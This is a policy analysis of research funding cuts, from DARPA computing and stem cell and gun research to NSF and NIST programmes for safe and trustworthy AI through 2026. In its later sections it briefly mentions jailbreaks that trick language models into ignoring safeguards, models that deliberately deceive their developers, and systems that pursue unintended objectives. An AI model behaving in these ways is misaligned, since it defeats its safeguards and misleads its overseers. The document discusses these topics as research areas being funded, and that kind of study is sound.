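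He was more persuasive when he challenged his critics to name research that was not being done for lack of money. Wulf later listed new models of computer security, reliable software, parallel computing and educational software, but these were broad areas, not specific projects. Wulf also argued that the harm from neglecting research is hard to see, because ideas take about 15 years to become products and nobody can predict which will matter. This is plausible, but the same argument would justify almost any research budget.

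DARPA was already asking for military relevance and quicker results during the Vietnam War. Several critics of its later retreat overstated the contrast when they said it had kept funding open-ended computing research through that war.

Tether's best example of long-term research was cognitive computing, a programme begun in 2002 to build machines that could reason and learn from experience. Wulf and Tom Leighton, who had chaired PITAC's study of security, admitted they did not know the programme well enough to judge it. The programme makes it hard to argue that DARPA had abandoned ambitious research. But computer scientists who worked on security or networks could not easily move into it, and Leighton doubted it would help with security.

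He also pointed to the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles that had attracted 195 teams, including 35 from universities. The winner would receive $2 million and the others nothing. A prize can attract new people to a problem, but teams cannot use it to pay doctoral students in the years before the race.

Cognitive computing also led to an early request for government-funded AI safety research. At the hearing, Representative Brad Sherman asked Tether whether DARPA would pay for work on preventing very capable computers from becoming self-aware and directing themselves. Tether called it an interesting question, suggested it might suit a university, and promised to try to have someone work on it, but he didn't name a sum or a date.

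### After the hearing

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Defense Department to review the long-term effects of its computing research strategy and report back with its fiscal 2007 budget, according to the Computing Research Association. The White House did not immediately renew the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC) when its term ended in June 2005.

Tether left DARPA in early 2009. Regina Dugan, who became director that July, set out to repair relations with universities. In May 2010 Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, addressed one of the professors' main complaints by instructing the department not to restrict publication of unclassified basic research, or of applied research done on campus, with narrow exceptions.

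It is harder to tell whether computer science departments recovered what they had lost. DARPA organised its budget around military problems, so finding out from its accounts would require searching through hundreds of projects again.

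## What happened in other sciences when state money stopped

DARPA's accounts are not detailed enough to show what happened to the computer scientists it stopped funding. The evidence from medicine is much better, because public databases list most grants and papers, and economists have used them to estimate how much research a cut prevents. Two of the best-known cases had openly political causes. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. American work in the field fell by about half, then recovered over several years. In 1996 Congress restricted federal spending on gun-violence research, and two decades later the field was still very small relative to the number of gun deaths.

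### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's 200 or more cell types. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, with money from the company Geron. A 1995 law barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed embryos, but the Clinton administration decided that agencies could pay for work on cells that others had already extracted. NIH invited proposals in 2000, but the Bush administration put them on hold.

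In August 2001 Bush announced a compromise that allowed federal grants for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing), but not for creating or studying new ones. States, companies and donors could still pay for any of this work. This was technically an increase, because no federal grant had supported such work before. But scientists had expected more, and few of the approved lines had much value for treatments because mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

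A researcher who wanted to use both approved and new stem cell lines had to keep two separate laboratories. Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells turn into brain cells at the Salk Institute in San Diego, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was "limiting my effort in this field" because it took time and resources from other things.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much research the policy prevented. They could not just count American papers, because the field was growing quickly and other countries were catching up with the United States in most sciences. Instead, they counted later papers that cited any of 16 early papers NIH had listed as seminal, reasoning that almost anyone who built on this work would have to cite at least one. They did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American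 scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but no new policy affected RNA interference. They then compared American with foreign authors in both fields.

Furman and colleagues estimated that the policy reduced American follow-up papers on stem cells by 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and an average of 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 they could no longer detect a gap. The estimates compare American papers with foreign ones, and stem cells with RNA interference. For example, if Americans wrote 100 follow-up papers for every 100 foreign ones in each field before the policy, a 59% loss means they later still wrote 100 on RNA interference but only 41 on stem cells.

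The 2001 figure is surprisingly large, because Bush announced the policy only in August, and Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. They attribute the early decline to uncertainty after the disputed presidential election, but accept that they cannot fully separate its effect from the policy's. If they are right, scientists held back before they knew what the rules would be. But papers from early 2001 mostly came from projects that began before the election, so something else may have contributed.

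The estimated American loss also depends on the comparison group. Furman and colleagues found similar results when they compared human embryonic stem cell research with RNA interference research and with other papers from the same journals. When they compared it with research on adult and animal stem cells, the loss showed up only in 2002 and 2003. Many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell, so the policy may have held back that research too. American stem cell science could also have been slipping for other reasons.

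Rich universities recovered first. The 25 top-ranked American universities lost 33% of their expected output on average and had almost fully recovered soon after 2003. Other American institutions lost 46% and had not recovered by 2007. Interviews by Furman and colleagues suggest the gap arose because the restrictions hurt most where researchers depended on federal money and could not easily find private donors.

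Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 private donors had given it about $50 million, roughly twice what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. But the institute only began paying out its first research grants, worth about $1.8 million, in 2005. It paid out $15.6 million in 2009, some of it from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Cornell, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and UCLA also each won pledges of more than $10 million. Across the country, private funding seems to have roughly matched public funding in the years after 2001, although nobody has precise figures. Many donors were interested in particular medical uses, such as treatments for diabetes, which may have left less money for basic research.

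Foreign partners also helped. The number of papers with only American authors fell the most, while the number Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then returned to the expected level. Britain, Israel and Singapore had more permissive rules, so a team could do the restricted part of a project there.

State money came too late to start the recovery. California and seven other states authorised money for the research or its facilities, but New Jersey was the first to pay for research projects, in December 2005, more than a year after the recovery began. Even in 2007, researchers had received only a limited part of the money states had approved. State money may have helped to sustain the recovery, especially at universities with few rich donors.

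Furman and colleagues were surprised by how resilient the field was, and concluded that the overall level of science funding may matter more than restrictions like this one. That seems reasonable for a rule that did not affect most researchers' other grants. But they studied papers rather than careers, so they cannot show whether the people who left between 2001 and 2003 came back.

### Gun-violence research after 1996

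In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress later extended similar restrictions to other agencies, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), but it never banned research on gun violence. The 1996 restriction is known as the Dickey Amendment.

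Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* (2013) that evidence linking gun ownership to health harms had prompted the Dickey Amendment. Afterward, CDC officials and researchers were unsure what they could study, and funding fell significantly. The Mansfield Amendment had also been vague, and Navy managers had applied it more strictly than their own scientists did. CDC officials had even more reason for caution, because a hostile congressman could see a study showing that guns make homes more dangerous as advocacy, however carefully the researchers had worded it.

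The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Funding for gun violence research low compared to other public health threats*, they took the 30 leading causes of death in the United States from 2004 to 2014 and collected federal research funding for each from 2004 to 2015. They then used the number of deaths to predict how much money and how many papers each cause would attract. MPR News' *Gun violence should be treated as public health crisis* (2017) gives their results for guns:

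| | Predicted from deaths | Observed | Observed as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 1.6% |
| Papers | 38,897 | 1,738 | 4.5% |

The $22 million amounts to less than $2 million a year. Gun violence killed about as many people as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but gun violence research received about 0.7% as much funding as sepsis research.

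The Trace's *Young Scientist Compared Gun Deaths to Other Leading Causes* (2017) reports that the sepsis comparison angered critics. A weakness of the method is that agencies don't distribute money in proportion to deaths, and some causes of death need far more expensive research than others. Stark and Shah also had no figures from before 1996, so they could not show how much of the gap the amendment caused, and gun research might have been underfunded without it. Still, a shortfall of more than 98% is hard to explain without politics, particularly since Ladapo and colleagues describe a fall in funding after the amendment.

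The field produced about 79 papers per million federal dollars, compared with the 28 implied by Stark and Shah's predictions. Foundations and universities presumably paid for some of the work, and researchers could do other studies cheaply with existing death records. The data cover only federal money, so they do not show how much each source contributed. These substitutes kept the field going, but it remained far smaller than predicted.

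The restriction also proved hard to undo. President Barack Obama asked for an extra $10 million for CDC gun research in every budget from fiscal 2014 to 2017, and Congress refused each time, according to Vice's *The Gun Lobby Is Suffocating Firearm Research*. Congress did not resume dedicated funding until fiscal 2020. By then 24 years had passed, enough to train four or five successive groups of doctoral students. Many professors who were established in 1996 had presumably retired, and few younger ones could have built careers on less than $2 million a year.

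Stem cell researchers attracted donors and companies with a famous discovery and the hope of new treatments. Gun researchers had few wealthy backers and no product to offer companies. This probably explains the different outcomes better than the wording of the two policies, since the stem cell rules were more explicit about what federal money could not fund.

### When private money replaces federal money

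*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) opens with the example of DARPA cutting its funding for university computer science. The government had partly justified that cut by pointing to rising company funding for universities. Babina and colleagues tested what happens to research when private money replaces government money. They obtained records of everyone paid from a research grant at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017, and matched them to tax records, patents and papers.

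Babina and colleagues studied sudden cuts in federal funding that had little to do with the researchers themselves. Comparing federally funded with privately funded researchers would be misleading, because the two groups may differ in ability and interests. The federal government divides its research spending into narrow programmes, such as one for cardiovascular disease. In 61 of these, funding fell by at least 40% in one year, after two fairly stable years, and later returned to its old level. Agencies typically make such cuts to give another programme more money that year.

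Babina and colleagues studied about 1,300 researchers who had received more than half of their funding from a programme whose budget was about to be cut. They compared these researchers, before and after the cut, with 16,700 researchers from 210 programmes that never had such a cut, and allowed for differences between lead researchers, universities and departments.

| Outcome for the affected researchers | Change after the cut |
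|---|---|
| Total research funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that already received some | Up 29% |
| Papers | Down 15% |
| Basic-research papers | Down 26% |
| Papers that patents later cited | Up 29% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech company | Down about 80% |

Private money therefore replaced part of what researchers had lost, mainly in fields where private funders were already active. Across all fields the rise was 15%, which could be due to chance. The lost papers tended to be more cited and in more prestigious journals, while the extra patents tended to be less cited and useful in fewer fields.

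Babina and colleagues think contracts are the main reason. Federal agencies typically claim no property rights over the results of a grant, so a researcher can publish them or start a company, whereas private companies usually ask for broad rights. More than 40% of the company-owned patents in the data belonged to a firm that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected if ownership were random. A shortage of money alone would not explain why patents increased, and a general shift towards applied work would not explain why start-ups fell, since founders also commercialise research.

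Some of these results are firmer than others. The 80% fall rests on very few cases, because in an average year only about 0.23% of researchers, or about three in a group of 1,300, worked at a new high-tech company. The overall fall in papers was no longer statistically significant when Babina and colleagues allowed for similarities between researchers in the same department or programme, but the fall in basic, highly cited and prestigious papers remained significant. Babina and colleagues also had to rely on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, so they could not measure how cuts affect computer scientists' conference papers.

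Babina and colleagues looked more closely at the possibility that agencies had cut programmes in fields that were running out of ideas. If so, companies in those fields should also have patented less, and fewer start-ups should have been founded. They checked whole industries and classes of patents and found no change.

Researchers whose last grant was at least two years old lost more than twice as much federal funding as those with newer grants, and accounted for nearly all the extra patents. Good researchers can therefore lose funding just because they are due to apply in a bad year. The programmes' budgets recovered in less than three years on average, but the affected researchers published fewer papers in leading journals for longer than that.

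### What laboratories do while they wait

Tham and colleagues showed that late NIH renewals drive staff out of laboratories that depend on one grant. Tham's earlier study found that a laboratory with secure funding spends at a steady rate for most of a grant. When a renewal is late, spending starts to fall behind about three months before the old grant expires and catches up about nine months after. Part of the difference before expiry may arise because laboratories that know their renewal is coming start spending it early.

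Payments to suppliers recovered more slowly than payments to staff. Universities can sometimes bridge a gap with their own money, but an administrator told Tham that this money was generally harder to get for people than for other costs. It is therefore hardest to get for the staff whom a laboratory would take longest to replace. Laboratories with several grants kept their spending stable but still employed somewhat fewer people on grants.

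Tham's estimates were too imprecise to show whether the interruptions reduced the number of papers. NIH may also renew its favourite laboratories first, so those renewed late could have been slightly weaker to begin with. This matters less for spending, which depends mostly on whether the money has arrived.

Politics can cause these delays even when nobody opposes the research. Congress usually fails to pass a budget by October 1, when the fiscal year starts, and passes temporary funding instead. Until NIH knows its final budget, it pays existing grants at a reduced rate and may postpone new ones and renewals. Tham recommends longer-term budgets for science agencies, and suggests that waiting to see whether better proposals arrive can do more harm than good.

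### If NIH had been 40% smaller

The damage from a cut can take decades to appear. *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* (Clancy, 2025) describes an attempt by Clancy and the economists Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat to trace it. The Trump administration had proposed cutting the NIH budget by nearly 40%, so the team used peer reviewers' scores to find the lowest-ranked 40% of NIH grants made between 1980 and 2007, which a smaller agency would not have funded. They then looked for links between those grants and new drugs.

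MIT's *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* (2025) covers 557 small-molecule drugs approved between 2000 and 2023. Patents for 14 of them directly acknowledged support from one of the lower-ranked grants, and patents for 51.4% cited at least one paper that such a grant had funded. One drug that drew on this research, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH*, is Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukaemia.

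These numbers do not mean that half of the drugs would be missing, because inventors cite papers for many reasons and some would have found another route to the same drug. The share fell to 11.7% under a stricter test, which required at least a quarter of a patent's citations to be to the lower-ranked research. The links might also understate the loss, because the analysis missed research after 2007 and papers that influenced a drug only through other papers. ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) quotes a more conventional modelling estimate that a lasting 10% cut would reduce new drug launches by 4.5%, or about two a year.

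The links give some support to William Wulf's 2005 argument to Congress that the harm from neglected research is hard to see at the time. They also suggest that reviewers' rankings are a poor guide to what an agency can safely drop. But the exercise assumes that NIH would have cut the lowest-ranked grants first. An administration that cuts by subject may also cancel some of the highest-ranked ones.

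### Early evidence on the cuts since 2025

Estimates like Furman's or Babina's need several years of later papers and employment records, so most early studies of the current American cuts count grants or survey researchers. Even estimates of the size of the cuts vary with the method. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counts over $3 billion in approved NIH and NSF grants that the administration cut or froze during 2025. ITIF, a technology think tank, reports that NIH alone had terminated more than 2,100 grants worth about $9.5 billion by May. The larger figure probably includes money that universities had already spent, and courts and agencies have since reinstated some grants.

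Steady total spending can hide a sharp fall in new grants. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) shows that members of a professional association for medical physicists received about as much from NIH in fiscal 2025 as in 2024. But new grants and competitive renewals fell by 51%, and the total held up only because NIH put 10% more into existing grants, mostly through multi-year extensions. At the National Cancer Institute, standard competitive grants to these researchers fell by 80%. Researchers with secure grants might have noticed little, but the odds were much worse for those due for renewal or starting a first laboratory, whom Babina and Tham found most vulnerable.

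Much of this came from delay. NIH awarded almost $5 billion less in the 12 months to June 30, 2025 than in the year before, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Robust NIH Funding Saves Lives, Strengthens America*. The agency then had to rush to commit money before it expired. The problem returned in 2026, when one NIH institute warned that it could leave up to $500 million unspent because it had too few staff to process grants, according to Powers Health's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026). The health department partly blamed an earlier government shutdown and said funding had returned to its usual pace. Michael Lauer, who used to run NIH's external grants, said scientists were rewriting applications instead of doing research.

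Surveys give a rough idea of how funding cuts affect researchers. *The ship is going down and we are powerless* reports a survey in which several researchers who train younger scientists had closed their laboratories or were thinking about it. Relatively few said they would choose a career in science if they were in graduate school now, and even some who had lost no money were very distressed. Upset people may be more likely to answer such a survey, so it cannot show how common these experiences are. The survey's results are consistent with the fall in American stem cell research in 2001, which began before anyone knew what the policy would be.

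Rich universities are better protected when state money stops. In July 2025, Harvard confirmed that it would temporarily cover 80% of expected expenses for most of its research that had lost federal grants (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Few universities could afford to do the same.

### How far this applies to AI safety

Human embryonic stem cell research was only three years old in 2001, and only a handful of laboratories in the world did it. AI safety is somewhat older but has grown so quickly that most of its researchers must be new to it. Stem cell research recovered despite being so young. Its small size may have helped, because a few large donors could make a real difference. Furman and colleagues warn that private money may not be able to do the same for bigger fields.

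People who recently joined the field can also leave it easily. A machine-learning student who loses a safety grant can move to a better-funded subject in the same department, using the same skills and often the same computers. Employment records would not show this loss. Counting follow-up papers, as Furman and colleagues did, would detect it better, although citations would also miss part of the field.

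Computing makes lost state money harder to replace in some ways. A donor who equipped a private stem cell laboratory in 2005 gave researchers something they could use for years, but an AI group that rents its processors has to keep paying after a one-off gift runs out. The laboratories Tham studied resumed paying staff sooner than they resumed buying from suppliers. If AI groups do the same after a funding gap, their students could be back at work before the groups can afford the experiments. But an AI group can share code and trained models with a foreign partner much more easily than a biologist can share living cells. The partnerships that protected some American stem cell research might therefore work even better for AI safety, provided that someone abroad pays for the computing.

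The largest difference is probably that AI companies want some of the research that university safety groups do, as well as the people who do it. Private money may therefore arrive faster and in larger amounts than in Babina's data. The conditions on that money could still cause similar problems, but probably more through control over publication than through patents, since company partners often require approval before academics publish. A study that measured only patents would then underestimate how much public research had become private.

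Company demand also varies by subject. Work on making models follow instructions is useful to the firms that sell them, so a university group that loses a grant for it has some chance of finding a sponsor. Research on misinformation or on bias in AI systems is closer to gun-violence research, because it is politically contested, its findings can embarrass the industry involved, and companies do little of it. A vague federal rule about such subjects could do more lasting harm than a larger cut to research that companies want.

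## Two federal programmes for safe and trustworthy AI, 2023–2026

In 2023 NSF started two programmes on AI safety and trust, with budgets of about $20 million each. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems funded technical safety research and took its last applications in January 2024, a year before the Trump administration took office. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which studies how people use and govern AI, was still awarding grants in 2026. TRAILS had looked more vulnerable when NSF began terminating diversity-related grants in 2025, because its funders first described it in terms of human rights and marginalized communities.

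### How NSF defined safety

NSF ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked philanthropies financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), came out in February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year, of up to $800,000 over three years for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million over four years for larger ones. Only universities and nonprofit research organisations could apply.

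A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car or a large language model. NSF wanted developers to ensure that these systems do not behave in undesirable ways when in use. Its examples included crashes, wrong predictions, and silent failures such as reporting unjustified confidence or "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last of these is close to the central concern of alignment research. NSF also invited methods for inspecting a model's internal logic, so interpretability was in scope.

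The requirements were stricter than the definition. Applicants had to say what safety meant for the whole system, precisely enough to prove or measure it. They also had to list their assumptions about the system's surroundings, and to provide and test a method for checking how far the system met the standard. Someone building a delivery robot, for example, might claim that it would hit a pedestrian on fewer than one trip in a million if its camera worked and the pavement was free of ice. They would then test the claim in simulation and on a real robot.

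Such a promise is much harder to make about a chatbot, because its surroundings include anything a user might type and people disagree about which answers are harmful. In *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that safety is less well defined for chatbots than for robots. They also report that most of the researchers NSF funded came from control theory (the mathematics of steering machines), formal methods (proving that software meets a specification) or the study of computer-controlled physical systems. The requirements probably favoured these fields because their researchers were already used to writing such guarantees.

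NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. That ruled out much of the work on jailbreaks, in which users trick a language model into ignoring its safeguards, and probably a good deal of red-teaming, one of the largest subjects in academic AI safety.

### What the programme paid for

NSF put $10.9 million into 11 first-round projects, all involving universities. Judging by NSF's short descriptions, only two were mainly about generative AI. Most of the others dealt with robots, vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

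*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes a typical project, at the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley, that aims to make robots safer in places their designers did not foresee. The researchers first train a robot on the hazards they can predict. Once operating, it must recognise when it has met something new and decide how much risk to take to learn more. A four-legged robot that slips on a patch of oil produces more useful safety data than one that walks on flat ground, so the researchers use data from the slip in the next round of training. They planned to test this in a search-and-rescue scenario.

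Language models also encounter situations unlike their training, but the project's method may not work for them because it depends on failures that do little harm. Nikolai Matni, who leads the project, said he was "okay with losing a few robots" along the way, but a developer could not accept failures so readily in a model that might help someone make a weapon.

The two generative AI projects were closer to alignment research. Harvard researchers set out to develop mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended. A team at UCLA and the University of Illinois proposed algorithms to check and enforce safety limits on what a model generates, partly to align the model with human values.

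At least two more projects appeared in autumn 2024, apparently from the second round. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, describes an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois. Developers often rely on people to judge whether a model's answers are safe, which is slow, and the judges disagree. Zhao and Zhang proposed measures that a computer could calculate from the answers themselves. They wanted to test three things:

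- whether a model recognises unfamiliar situations
- whether it gives consistent answers in similar contexts
- whether it serves the user's aims without misleading them

They would then retrain open models to behave better, and use repeated prompting for closed models that they could not retrain.

This is alignment research in the ordinary sense, and it is the closest of the projects described here to current language models. But it mainly targeted false, inconsistent and harmful answers. It did not set out to study models that deliberately deceive their developers or to test for dangerous abilities, two of the areas with the least academic work.

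Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech received $400,000 for the other project, which combined two kinds of reinforcement learning in autonomous machines. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a drone that avoids a telephone pole without waiting for a human. Vamvoudakis also had a new $480,000 project from the Army Research Office and a gift from the software company MathWorks, so his group did not depend on a single grant.

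The programme added to university research on safety, but only a small part of that research was on the models that now dominate the field. NSF had planned to spend $20 million, so the second round would have had about $9 million if the agency kept to its budget.

### A donor's money under a government's rules

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of its planned budget. NSF managed the peer review and chose the winners. The donors could observe the process, read anonymised reviews, and later see progress reports. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. Any influence the donors had therefore came mostly at the start, when they and NSF agreed on the programme's subject.

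This arrangement was attractive to university laboratories. The awards lasted up to three or four years, long enough to support a student through most of a doctorate, and NSF set no special limit on overhead. They were also standard grants, so researchers did not have to wait for yearly instalments or depend on the donor's continued goodwill.

The programme took months to award money. First-round applicants submitted proposals in May 2023, and Penn had its awards by December. The Illinois award became public eight months after the January 2024 deadline. Such waits are normal for new projects but too long for researchers trying to bridge a funding gap.

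The donors' money was also exposed to the programme's political risk, because Open Philanthropy had given it to NSF to distribute and presumably could not have used it to keep paying a laboratory whose award NSF had terminated. By funding a university directly, Open Philanthropy could choose a subject closer to its own concerns. In January 2024 it recommended $1 million for a two-year Harvard study of whether language models form internal models of their users and of themselves, according to Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*.

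### The dispute over NIST and RAND

Open Philanthropy's connections caused more trouble at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered NIST to greatly expand its work on AI, and the agency began setting up the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had little money and would almost certainly need outside researchers.

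On November 2, NIST staff told the House Science Committee's staff that the agency planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. A committee spokeswoman gave this account in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. She said lawmakers became more concerned when NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on November 17 or at a congressional briefing on December 11. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter said one of the groups was the RAND Corporation, a think tank, but the committee would not confirm this.

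On December 14, six members of the committee, including its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST's director. They praised the agency's work on AI but criticized AI safety research. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), they wrote that the field's findings were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from experts, and that researchers disagreed about its scope and definitions. They worried that NIST might pay for invalid evaluation methods or for research hidden by corporate secrecy. They cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as one example of work without academic peer review. They asked for a staff briefing on how NIST would award the grants.

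RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has made reducing catastrophic AI risk one of its main causes. Critics told Politico that the movement exaggerated such risks, and some suspected that its ties to AI companies served the companies' interests. These criticisms probably made the planned grant more controversial, but the letter focused on scientific quality and transparency.

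A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. The spokesperson promised that NIST would work openly and said it maintained its scientific independence, but would not say whether it had planned to fund RAND.

The lawmakers' complaint about process was reasonable. A direct award is faster, which matters to an agency with an urgent task and few staff, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the winner was the best choice. Universities might have gained from a competition, since their researchers could have applied and were used to peer review. NSF had already shown, with money from the same donor, that a public call and independent review could keep the donor out of the selection.

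### Why the safety programme ended

NSF ended Safe Learning-Enabled Systems on schedule and did not renew it. The 2023 call described a programme for fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and NSF held both planned rounds. The programme's web page, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is now marked "Archived", with no explanation and no mention of a successor. The timing makes politics an unlikely cause of the original closure, but it is harder to rule out politics as a reason why NSF has not started a similar programme since 2025.

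The researchers had hoped for more funding. Zhao and Zhang said in 2024 that they planned to ask NSF for further support when their award ended. In February 2025, investigators from the programme met at Penn with specialists in language models and machine-learning theory, and several NSF officials attended. Alur and colleagues' report on the meeting refers to the "first two iterations" of the call, suggesting that there might be others. They proposed a broader research agenda than the old programme's, including attacks on language models and AI agents. They argued that safety is hard to turn into profit, so companies give it less priority and governments should pay academics to study it. The participants would have benefited from such a programme, but their argument fits the evidence that companies neglect some safety subjects.

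Safety researchers can still apply to NSF's general computer science programmes, where they compete with the rest of the discipline. Existing projects also continue, and a four-year project from the second round could run into 2028. FindGrants lists one award, number 2612141, worth up to $400,000 and ending on July 31, 2027. This may be an existing award that NSF reissued, as it does when an investigator changes university. The number suggests that NSF issued it in 2026, but the abstract appears to match that of Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a first-round project shared with the University of Nebraska. The listing is therefore not good evidence of new funding.

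There is no clear sign that NSF terminated any of the programme's awards, although it terminated at least 85 other computer science grants, according to the *NSF Summary* by Grant Witness, a project that tracks disrupted grants. The public records could easily miss a terminated or suspended award. Grant Witness (2026) noted in May 2026 that NSF had not updated its list of terminated grants since June 2025. Suspensions do not appear in public grant records.

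Four of the 11 first-round projects involved Harvard, UCLA or Berkeley, all of which later had federal grants halted. NSF suspended 280 grants at UCLA around the beginning of August 2025, including many in computer science (Shan, *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*, 2025). It reinstated them after a court ruling that month (UCLA, *2025 Federal Administration Transition*, 2025). If UCLA's safety award was among them, the project probably lost only a few weeks.

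### TRAILS

NSF and NIST launched TRAILS in May 2023 with a $20 million award to the University of Maryland, George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell. NIST (2023) announced a plan to move AI away from being driven mainly by technological innovation and towards ethics, human rights and support for communities "whose voices have been marginalized".

Two years later, such language appeared to put grants at risk. On April 18, 2025, NSF's director said that projects with "more narrow impact limited to subgroups of people" defined by protected characteristics did not fit the agency's priorities. The Daily Northwestern (2025) reports that NSF then terminated a $1.4 million grant for an online course on inclusive science teaching, with more than half of the money unpaid.

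TRAILS continued to make seed grants, small awards that help researchers start a project and then apply for larger sums elsewhere. UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* (2024), TRAILS (2025) and a 2026 announcement from TRAILS give the details of three rounds:

| Announced | Grants | Total | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | Education disparities by race and location; trust in self-driving vehicles |
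| July 2025 | 7 | Just over $750,000 | Auditing language models; public red-teaming contests |
| 2026 | 5 | Just over $515,000 | Safer drones; how local governments manage AI |

The 2026 round was about 31% smaller than the one before. The drop is weak evidence of financial trouble, because the three rounds total less than a tenth of the original award. The rounds do show that the institute could still start new projects more than a year after NSF changed its priorities.

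The institute changed its description of itself more than its activities. In 2023 it described innovation as something to move away from, but by July 2025 it wanted to encourage "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and human flourishing. In 2026 it emphasised public trust, accountability and the needs of society. The institute may have reworded its mission for political reasons, much as military research managers rewrote project descriptions after the Mansfield Amendment, but it could also have been following a wider change in how people talked about AI.

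New wording alone probably does not explain why TRAILS survived. NIST's page still carried the original description after an update in February 2025, and one of the 2026 seed projects is meant to prepare "a more diverse workforce" for public health. The abstract of award 2612141, from the safety programme, also includes a promise to give priority to students from underrepresented minority groups. TRAILS may have been safer because its research was never limited to particular groups. It studied trust in AI generally and aimed to give marginalized people a say in the technology.

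Because the programme survived, some evaluation research continued, but little work on alignment did. One team funded in the 2025 round is building open-source tools that let outsiders test how a language model behaves for particular users and contexts. Another is running competitions where the public looks for a model's faults. Most of the other projects are about education, law, government or how people decide what to trust.

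The seed grants are too small to keep a team together for long, so the researchers need other funders. One project from the first round led to $4.5 million from the Gates Foundation and the Walton Family Foundation for using AI to improve mathematics teaching. Both foundations have an established interest in education, and the auditing and red-teaming teams will have to find a funder with a similar interest in evaluation.

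## The National Science Foundation since 2025

University researchers whose safety programme has closed can still apply to NSF's general computer science programmes, but NSF has been making far fewer grants. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, Congress cut the agency's appropriation by about 3%, from $9.06 billion to $8.75 billion, yet the number of new awards fell by 43%. NSF also terminated more than a thousand existing grants in 2025 and finished fiscal 2026 with over $1 billion unspent. The terminations mostly affected education and social science. Computer scientists lost much more from the slowdown in new awards than from the terminations, and safety researchers probably did too.

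### The terminations

In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, released a report on 3,483 NSF grants that his investigators called "questionable". They said the projects promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or neo-Marxist ideas. Democrats on the House science committee replied that the investigators had misread scientific terms, in one case treating "biodiversity" as a DEI word.

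The Trump administration tried to freeze payments on existing NSF grants in January 2025. *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (Miller and Zimmer, 2025) reports that a court's temporary restraining order lifted the freeze and barred NSF from terminating grants to comply with the president's executive orders, including one against DEI. WBHM's *“Unprecedented”* reports that NSF staff meanwhile searched tens of thousands of grants for hundreds of DEI-related words, such as "diverse" and "underrepresented".

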